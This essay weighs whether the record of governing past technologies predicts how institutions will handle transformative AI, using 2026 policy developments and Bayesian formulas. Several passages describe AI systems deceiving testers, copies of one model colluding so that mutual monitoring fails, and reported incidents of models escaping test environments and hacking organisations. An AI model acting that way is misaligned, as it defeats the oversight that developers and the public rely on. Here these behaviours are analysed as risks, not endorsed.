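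Spending on AI has since grown quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth makes the forecast of slow adoption less certain but does not refute it, because revenue can grow this fast while AI remains a small part of the economy.

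Slow adoption mainly protects against harms that arise when ordinary organisations start using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without going through a slow adoption process. AI companies can also use their own models for research, as in the work METR studied, long before a hospital would trust them. Past institutions needed time between the first clear evidence of a danger and harm that nobody could contain. Today's institutions may well still have that time with AI in hospitals, but less of it with cyberattacks or with systems that AI companies use internally.

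### A technology with no single use

Someone who thinks AI is too general to regulate can argue as follows:

1. Past rules worked because a specialised regulator could learn one industry and its dangers.
2. AI has no single industry, use or kind of harm.
3. Therefore, no regulator can do the same for AI.

Electricity and computing are counterexamples to Premise 1. No single agency ever regulated every use of electricity. In the 1890s American fire insurers supported a laboratory that tested electrical products, and a national code set standards for wiring. Other bodies dealt with power companies' prices and workers' safety. Governments likewise regulate most computing by its use, with separate rules for software in aircraft, medical devices and banks.

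Narayanan and Kapoor want to treat AI in the same way. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords. Email filters and secure browsers are therefore a better defence than a model that refuses to write the email.

They don't expect every use to go equally well. They argue that self-driving car companies with poor safety practices mostly lost out. Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Social media companies faced less pressure, because it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media, so a forecaster should not expect one success rate for all of them.

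The comparison with electricity is weakest where many products share one AI model. A faulty toaster endangers one house, but a flaw in a popular model can appear in thousands of products at once. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s as a reason not to let a few companies control AI. The example also shows that a danger can lie in a shared system, which a regulator of banks or hospitals may have no power to fix.

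Plenty of history is therefore still relevant to AI, even though AI is a general technology. The record of an industry's regulator still applies to harms within that industry. For flaws in a shared model, the closest precedent is software security, which governments and companies handled badly for decades.

### Systems that can plan and deceive

Cars and reactors do not try to mislead the people who inspect them. This suggests a fourth argument:

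1. Tests helped to make past technologies safe because a machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
2. Advanced AI systems can recognise a test, plan around it and mislead the people running it.
3. Therefore, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a car or a reactor.

Premise 1 has exceptions. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Researchers had found the higher emissions on the road by measuring exhaust there. But people at Volkswagen had planned the deception, and courts could punish them for it.

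The Volkswagen case also suggests a reply, since governments have long regulated people and firms, which plan and deceive. They use surprise inspections, independent auditors and rewards for informants, and they divide responsibility so that no one can commit fraud alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading AI models, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They expect better AI to help detect deception, and they would give each system access only to what its task requires.

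Some of these methods could work better on AI than on people. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, go back to an earlier version and run it thousands of times in slightly different situations, whereas a regulator can't rerun a board meeting to see whether the directors would behave differently without an auditor present.

Other methods depend on conditions that AI may lack. Managers fear prison, and accomplices may confess, but it is unclear what would deter an AI system or give it a reason to inform on another. Human power also has limits. Carlsmith notes that nobody today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. He asks how much our sense of safety from one another depends on such limits and how much on people's good intentions.

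Using copies of one AI model makes this problem worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten AI systems check one another's work, and that each has a 10% chance of being willing to hide a dangerous act. If the chances are independent, all ten will be willing in about one case in ten billion. If the ten are copies of one model and always make the same choice, all ten will be willing in one case in ten.

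In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of a superintelligence with its own goals and trace current debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s. That history explains why the idea is familiar, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal. The ability to deceive meets the criterion because it weakens ordinary product testing. The record of regulating firms is a better comparison, at least while AI systems are no more capable than the people and tools checking them.

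### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest argument that the record still applies, classing AI with electricity and the internet. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates inventing AI methods from building products with them and from people's decisions to use those products. Invention can be fast while product development and adoption take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world, and they think people can limit its power even if its capability keeps growing. They expect much of human work to become supervising AI, partly because businesses will not want systems that make costly errors.

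Employers in American clothing factories, meatpacking plants and mines once competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so their case does not rely on companies being careful. They also doubt that countries will race to adopt unsafe AI, because most accidents would hurt a country's own people. They point out that nuclear weapons led to an arms race but nuclear power did not. This comparison does not cover military AI, which they explicitly exclude.

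They also say how their optimism about accidents could prove wrong. The rewards of racing might be unusually large, a company might be so big that its failure would bring down much of society, or an AI system might escape and copy itself. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until astronomers measured its path better. A risk that is speculative in this sense can still deserve a great deal of attention.

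Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for familiar patterns to hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is a reasonable starting point for predicting how quickly hospitals or law firms will adopt AI. It is less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because they describe only the outcome they consider the median. The median outcome could be manageable even if there were a one-in-five chance of disaster. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also objects that gradual effects would not be enough to place AI in the same class as past technologies.

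In an essay, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argues that AI is continuous with earlier technology because its core ideas are decades old. It traces the general-purpose computer to the 1930s, neural networks to the 1940s and machine learning to the 1950s. It argues that AI became useful recently because of better data and cheaper computing, not a fundamental breakthrough. ITIF doubts that AI will match the effects of electricity, and expects "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements" to keep its risks manageable. But a technology with a long history can still have sudden effects. Physicists had studied radioactivity for almost fifty years before 1945, when the atomic bomb changed warfare within days.

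Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, also defends continuity, arguing that institutions eventually absorbed every past upheaval, while accepting that AI could bring extreme risks of a new kind. His examples include the Black Death and contact between Europe and the Americas after 1492. In the Americas, disease and conquest killed most of the indigenous population and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states. The institutions that absorbed the shock largely belonged to the conquerors, so the case is poor evidence that the people facing an upheaval will keep control of it.

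### What the continuity view looks like after 2026

*AI as Normal Technology* described AI's effect on real software engineering as modest and suggested that research on AI methods might be stuck on established ideas. METR's findings count against both claims, at least at Anthropic. They don't undermine the main argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor meant it to hold however fast the methods improve. Their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events is also more doubtful now, because the Forecasting Research Institute has since found that AI systems have probably matched superforecasters.

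Other claims have held up better. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, as one would expect from slow adoption. They had also warned that the abilities that are easiest to measure are often the least important in professional work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced for them. METR's figure does not contradict this, since it mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

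Makrehchi proposed testing for a break with the past by checking whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. METR found that AI was materially speeding up AI research, but that human researchers were still directing the research. This is closer to a break than the continuity view suggested in 2025, but it is not yet one.

Kapoor and colleagues now take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into unchanging institutions. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace.

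In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. The 2026 restatement says that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". These claims are compatible, because the interventions Narayanan and Kapoor opposed were mainly restrictions on who may have powerful AI, and they had already called for more resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. But if institutions must change dramatically to cope, their past performance is weaker evidence that they will cope. Their strategy also depends on governments building resilience, which governments have often done badly. Narayanan and Kapoor call American policy on resilience so far "underwhelming" and blame it partly on decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures.

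### Why novelty also weakens the evidence from failures

Past failures, like past successes, remain relevant if a new feature of AI makes an old problem harder, but they are much less relevant if it replaces that problem with a different one.

AI's speed mostly makes an old problem harder, so the decades that governments took to deal with asbestos are still relevant evidence. AI's ability to deceive creates a different problem. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme shows that treaties without inspectors can fail, but it is almost no help in judging whether engineers can detect deception by an AI system.

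Some of AI's new features may also remove causes of past failure. A carmaker has to persuade owners to bring their cars in for repair, whereas an AI company can correct a model running on its own computers for every user at once. That advantage disappears if the company has published the weights. AI can also help defenders. Google, for example, added language models to the tools it uses to search open-source software for faults.

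A simple calculation shows the overall effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a good record would suggest a 70% chance of governing transformative AI successfully and a bad record 30%. Someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI is too different for either record to apply, and would then guess 50%. With the good record, their estimate should be

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58

or 58%, and with the bad record it should be 42%. Novelty has reduced the gap between the two from 40 percentage points to 16, and it has weakened the pessimist's evidence exactly as much as the optimist's.

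Doubting that the record applies to AI does not amount to forecasting disaster. If the same person replaced the 50% guess with 10%, the estimate with the good record would fall from 58% to 34%, but the whole drop would come from the new guess, which needs its own argument. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one, based on how hard they think it is to control what an AI system will pursue. That argument needs evidence about AI systems, because AI's novelty alone supports neither 10% nor 50%. If any guess from 20% to 80% seems reasonable, the estimate with the good record could be anywhere from 40% to 76%. More cases from the history of other technologies would do little to narrow that range.

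## Using the governance of AI so far as evidence

Governments and companies have spent several years trying to govern AI. Their record so far is the closest comparison for predicting how they will handle transformative AI, because many of the same legislatures, companies and rival states will probably be involved and will face many of the same obstacles.

One close case can be worth more than any number of distant ones. In an earlier set of invented figures, even proof that institutions are competent could not raise the chance of success with AI above 55%, so a thousand cases about cars and drugs could not either. Present AI governance can reveal something more specific, such as whether institutions can keep up with companies that are racing one another. Suppose that institutions able to do this would succeed with transformative AI 80% of the time and others only 20%, and that we start out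 thinking the two kinds equally likely. One piece of evidence that is three times as probable from able institutions raises the chance that ours are able to 75%. The chance of success is then

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

or 65%.

How well institutions govern today's AI is probably only a loose guide to how well they would govern transformative AI. Today's systems are weaker than transformative AI would be, so an institution can succeed with them and still fail later. The stakes are also lower, so companies and states gain less by breaking the rules. But lower stakes have also given governments less reason to try hard, which makes their failures weaker evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and most attempts to govern such systems are unfinished, so early verdicts on them may prove as wrong as the early verdicts on the Biological Weapons Convention.

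Each development should be judged by how strongly it favours the claim that institutions will cope with transformative AI over the claim that they won't. Several of the most important developments of 2026 were responses to the same events. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that several AI companies disclosed that summer that their models had escaped test environments or otherwise acted on their own initiative, and had hacked other organisations.

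### European enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated these requests as the first real test of the rules. The Commission had taken no further action by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

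The powers took effect on schedule, and the Commission began asking questions within three months. Both are weak evidence that institutions will cope, but a regulator that was going to achieve very little would probably also begin by asking questions. The Commission's record suggests that stronger evidence will take years. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. At that speed, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029.

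It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and the incidents occurred during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, the EU may have little control over a company's strongest models in the months before release, when the company may already be using them for its own research. A ruling that the Act covers internal testing would be much better evidence than the requests.

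### The American bills

The US Congress has moved quickly by its own standards but has not passed a law on the most capable models. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The online post *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that this was only seven weeks after the first discussion draft. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

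*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

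Republican support shrank as the proposals grew stronger. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

The lack of a law is weak evidence, because Congress rarely passes anything important within months. Suppose the chance of a strong AI law within five months was 10% if institutions will cope and 2% if they won't. The chance of no law was then 90% or 98%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.92 and barely lowers the odds that they will cope. The contents of the bills are mildly encouraging and roughly cancel this out. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again, and the number of Republicans who join them will be more informative.

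### How OpenAI and Anthropic treated their own rules

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company planned to release it. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet that threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

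OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). At the end of that month, it also cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Of the developments considered here, this one is the strongest evidence for coping. OpenAI wrote the rule before it knew which model would trigger it, and then accepted a cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI also could not easily afford to slow down. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion in the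 second quarter and that investors were disappointed with its growth.

There are several reasons to discount the evidence. Outsiders could not check what OpenAI had fixed, and some internet users Liu cited suspected that a safety pause could be a cover for a training run that was going badly. OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing in September than it seems. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The company's precautions had also failed once already. It was not monitoring the model that escaped in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

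OpenAI then rewrote its rules. When a company does so just as a model reaches a limit, the rules may be out of date or the company may want to loosen them, but OpenAI made its rules on containing models stricter. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the September pause lasted eleven days, and the most advanced training now runs without live internet access. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models also need a review before staff use them and another before release.

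OpenAI has introduced safety cases too. These are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called the full version an aspiration in September, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI also still decides whether its own safety cases are good enough.

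Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision that critics cited in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed, among the features that companies' policies shared, promises to halt development if dangerous abilities appeared before safeguards were ready. Dropping such a promise is more likely if institutions will not cope with transformative AI than if they will. Without a national law, Americans depended heavily on voluntary commitments, and Anthropic could remove this one by editing its own policy.

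Still, the change is weaker evidence than a company breaking a binding rule would be. A promise to stop alone may achieve little if rivals carry on, and a company can drop it while supporting a limit that binds everyone. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. In August Altman wrote that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the field agreed on standards. Within six months, two leading companies had moved in opposite directions on whether to commit to stopping alone, so neither should be taken as typical of the industry.

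### Talks between states

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on keeping it safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump announced that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement.

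Meetings like these are slightly more likely if institutions will cope, since agreements between rivals usually start with talks. But the statements require almost nothing of either government, and each can later describe an unwritten agreement however it likes. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The 2026 statements cover more but commit the two countries to less. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow signed a hotline agreement within eight months and the Partial Test Ban Treaty within ten. A published American-Chinese text by the summer of 2027 would be a comparable achievement.

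The United Nations has been much slower. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, published that month by The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Even if the experts meet their deadline, the text will have taken 15 years. The decision is good news, but the delay is more informative, and it is more likely if institutions won't cope with transformative AI than if they will.

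Some of the delay comes from the forum, which works by consensus, so a few reluctant military powers can delay an agreement. When the same forum failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, other governments negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Negotiating outside the forum would be much less useful for advanced AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

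### Noticing, agreeing, complying and acting in time

Governments' record on AI is strongest in noticing the danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among American officials, who had spent months dismissing the risks to national security. But attention can also fade. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in 2023 governments held a safety summit and OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models. Later the American government opposed state AI rules, and the international meetings shifted their focus towards investment.

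Governments still depend on companies to tell them what has gone wrong. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in telling the Senate that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. Outsiders sometimes find incidents themselves, as when the AI evaluator Transluce reported one that OpenAI had not confirmed.

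Agreement has come most easily on disclosure. The EU and California have disclosure laws in force, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Disclosure is useful, but it requires companies to give up very little. There is no such agreement on when a company must abandon a profitable model, or on who should decide.

There is little evidence on compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match the requirements in California and the EU, so the laws have at least changed what companies write down. No completed EU investigation yet lets outsiders judge whether the practices match the documents. The campaign groups ask for mandatory, independent audits in their letter for much the same reason. The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence that AI systems themselves sometimes break the limits their developers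 set.

Institutions have differed most in how quickly they acted. OpenAI changed course within weeks of its July incident. The Commission took about three months to send its questions. A White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has passed no law on the most capable models, and the UN took 13 years to start drafting.

The quickest measures are the easiest to reverse, since a company can end its own pause and a president can withdraw a deadline. A law would last longer but come later. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly three years.

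The responses therefore give some support to the expectation that a warning disaster would prompt institutions to act, but less to the hope that a lasting rule would follow in time. Nobody has had to keep up an expensive restriction for a year or more while a rival pulled ahead, and governing transformative AI might require that kind of restraint.

### One cause counted several times

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all six developments is correct only if each development adds evidence that the others don't. The ratios in this table are rough judgements, given only for illustration.

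| Development | Illustrative ratio | Probable main cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement begins | 1.2 | A law passed in 2024, then the summer's incidents |
| Three American bills, none passed | 1.1 | New hacking abilities and the summer's incidents |
| OpenAI's pauses and new rules | 1.5 | New hacking abilities and the summer's incidents |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral commitments to pause | 0.6 | Competition between companies |
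| American-Chinese statements without a published agreement | 1.2 | Shared alarm, limited by rivalry |
| UN starts drafting after 13 years | 0.7 | Military competition and the need for consensus |

Together the likelihood ratios multiply to almost exactly 1, which would leave an estimate of 50% unchanged. But the four encouraging developments largely reflect the same fact, that frightening abilities and incidents make institutions act. Once we know that OpenAI was alarmed enough to stop training, the Commission's questions are unsurprising. Suppose the chance of those questions, given OpenAI's alarm, was 95% if institutions will cope and 90% if they won't. Their ratio then drops from 1.2 to about 1.06. The EU's powers are more independent evidence than the questions are, because legislators created those powers two years before the incidents.

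In the extreme case, the other three encouraging developments add nothing to OpenAI's 1.5. The product is then 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.63, which lowers an estimate of 50% to 39%.

To be fair, we should apply that correction to the bad news too. Anthropic's change of policy and the UN's delay may both have happened because nobody wants to accept limits that a rival might ignore. If the delay adds nothing to the 0.6 for Anthropic, the total becomes 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, and the estimate is 47%.

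The same problem arises when someone adds these developments to the older history. We already knew from asbestos and tobacco that legislatures can be slow, so we learn little from another slow legislature and would learn more from a fast one.

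## Calculating how far the record should move an estimate

An analyst who has counted the past cases, corrected the count and compared their causes with AI's still has to turn the results into a probability, and four formulas can help. The examples use invented numbers, and most share a record of eight successes in ten attempts to govern a dangerous technology. This record already includes corrections for luck and missing cases, but not the survival correction.

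### Laplace's rule of succession

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. His formula, the rule of succession, is

P(next case succeeds) = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

where n is the number of past cases and s is the number that succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 cases it gives 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, slightly less than the raw success rate of 80%. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a short run of successes never produces certainty. Three successes in three cases give 80%, and no cases at all give 50%. The number of successes can also be a fraction. If historians decide that two of the eight successes were partly luck and should count as half each, s falls to 7 and the answer to 67%.

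The logician John Venn, the economist John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule (Zabell 1989). They had reason to, because its assumptions are strong. It treats every possible success rate as equally likely before the first case. It also requires the cases to be independent once the success rate is fixed, an assumption that the philosopher John D. Norton identifies in Laplace's calculation. Finally, it requires the next case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that shuffling the order of the series leaves the probabilities unchanged (*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, 2023).

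Exchangeability is the hardest of these to defend for AI. Someone who treats the cases as exchangeable has to consider a history in which institutions succeed with everything except aircraft just as likely as one in which they succeed with everything except AI, and hardly anyone in this debate does. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in his early work, would have let an analyst who knows little about AI assume exchangeability as a neutral default. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts this with the view of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who thought that exchangeability was a personal judgement that required knowledge of the cases. De Finetti's view is better here, because not knowing how AI differs from aircraft is no reason to believe that it doesn't.

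The 50% starting point can also be badly wrong. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found that Laplace's rule has severe problems when applied to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. If each year counts as one attempt, the rule gives researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. Davidson therefore used a more general version of the rule, in which the forecaster chooses the probability for the first attempt, and analysts of AI governance need to be able to choose it too.

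### Giving past cases a transfer weight

De Finetti also considered cases that are alike but not interchangeable. Someone tossing two similar coins might think that the order of each coin's tosses doesn't matter, but that it does matter which coin produced which result. Even so, a long run of heads from one coin should make them somewhat more confident of getting heads from the other. Huttegger notes that de Finetti regarded this as a kind of reasoning by analogy.

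A transfer weight expresses the strength of such an analogy as a number from 0 to 1. It says how much one past case counts compared with a case of the same kind as AI. At 0.2, five past cases count as much as one. The formula is

estimate = (α + a·s) ÷ (α + β + a·n)

where a is the transfer weight, and s and n are the successes and cases as before. The numbers α and β describe the analyst's view before considering the record, as if they had already seen α successes and β failures with technologies like AI. Statisticians call this starting view a Beta(α, β) prior. Someone with a Beta(1, 3) prior starts at 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, and holds that view about as firmly as if it came from four cases. With the usual record of 8 successes in 10, different weights give:

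| Transfer weight a | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 2.6 ÷ 6 | 43% |
| 1 | 9 ÷ 14 | 64% |

This method comes from medical statistics, where it is called the power prior. If the true success rate is p, the probability of eight particular successes and two particular failures is p⁸(1 − p)². Raising this to the power of 0.2 gives p¹·⁶(1 − p)⁰·⁴, so the record counts as 1.6 successes and 0.4 failures. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* uses the same formula to apply results from a drug trial in adults to one in children. The adult results are valuable because children are hard to recruit for trials, but statisticians discount them because children may respond differently.

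The starting view must not already include the record. If someone's 25% partly reflects how institutions handled cars and social media, putting those cases into the formula counts them twice. The 25% should come from evidence about AI itself, such as how hard AI systems are to control.

A single weight is also too crude when the cases are as different as seat belts and plutonium. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives each set of past data its own weight. When each set is a single case, a·s becomes the sum of the weights of the successes, and a·n the sum of all the weights. This makes the method more realistic but also much easier to abuse. If the eight successes get a weight of 0.1 each and the two failures 0.5 each, the estimate is 1.8 ÷ 5.8, or 31%. Swapping the weights raises it to 61%, with the same record and starting view.

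An analyst may have good reason to give failures more weight than successes, since failing at an easier problem is more informative than succeeding at one. But the analyst should state that reason for each case, and preferably choose the weight before looking up the outcome.

A fixed weight has another drawback, which is that enough cases will outweigh any starting view. With a weight of 0.2 and 800 successes in 1,000 cases, the analyst who began at 25% ends at 79%, however different AI may be. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, worked out how the weight should shrink as the record grows. When the only unknown is a success rate, the weight that gives the most accurate probabilities is

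a* = 1 ÷ (1 + 2nD)

Here D measures the difference between the success rate in the past cases, q, and the rate in cases like the new one, r:

D = q ln(q ÷ r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − r))

Suppose that institutions succeeded 80% of the time in the past but would succeed only 50% of the time with technologies like AI. D is then about 0.19, and the best weight is about 0.21 for ten cases and 0.0026 for 1,000. The record never counts as more than 1 ÷ (2D) cases of the new kind, or about 2.6 here, however long it grows. The analyst with the Beta(1, 3) prior would reach an estimate of 44% after ten cases and 47% after 1,000.

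D depends on the success rate for technologies like AI, which is what the analyst wants to know. Reznik argues that a rough guess is enough, because a weight twice as large as the best one makes the forecasts only slightly worse. But ignoring the difference altogether, by giving full weight to a large record from a different kind of case, can lead to far worse forecasts than having no record. Reznik derived the formula for larger samples than the history of technology provides, so it can suggest only the rough size of a transfer weight.

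### Past cases that share a cause

The formulas so far treat ten cases as ten separate pieces of evidence, but many of them are not separate. For example, the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the escape from thalidomide belong to one chain of events, so listing them as three successes largely counts the history of one agency three times.

A standard correction replaces the number of cases with a smaller effective number:

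effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two outcomes, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for cases that always turn out the same way. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes by finding the number of independent cases that would leave the success rate as uncertain as the correlated cases do. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.3 count as 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7, independent cases. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. If the success rate is 80%, it means that learning of one failure lowers the chance of success in another case to 56%.

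Biologists face the same problem when they measure many cells from a few animals. In an example from *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a laboratory takes 20 heart cells from each of ten rats. If cells from the same rat have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 cells provide about as much information as 19 independent cells.

If 80% of the 2.7 effective cases are successes, Laplace's rule gives 67% instead of 75%. This is an approximation, because the correction matches only the uncertainty of the average. With a correlation of 0.3, no number of cases can count as more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, effective cases.

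Dependent opinions, like dependent cases, should count for less than independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) found that an additional expert usually adds very little when their views are correlated with those of the existing experts. Ten essays that all base their optimism on the ozone treaty are therefore not much stronger evidence than one.

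Whether a shared cause makes the record less useful for AI depends on what the cause is. Suppose past cases turned out alike because the same legislature handled them, and that legislature will also handle AI. The analyst then has few independent cases, but they concern the right institution, which justifies a higher transfer weight. If the cases turned out alike because the technologies all changed slowly, that is a reason to lower the transfer weight.

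### The chance that the past pattern applies

A transfer weight assumes that every past case is somewhat relevant. Someone who suspects that the record is either a good guide or nearly useless needs a mixture, the kind of average that showed earlier how novelty weakens the record:

estimate = t × p(past) + (1 − t) × p(new)

t is the probability that the past pattern applies to AI. The chance of success is p(past) if it applies and p(new) if it doesn't. With t = 0.4, p(past) = 0.8 and p(new) = 0.3, the estimate is (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.3), or 50%.

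Even a perfect historical record, with p(past) equal to 1, would raise the estimate only to 0.4 + 0.18, or 58%. A record of only failures would lower it to 18%. If the analyst instead became certain that the past pattern applies, the estimate would rise to 80% without any new cases, so the dispute over t matters more than a longer list of successes.

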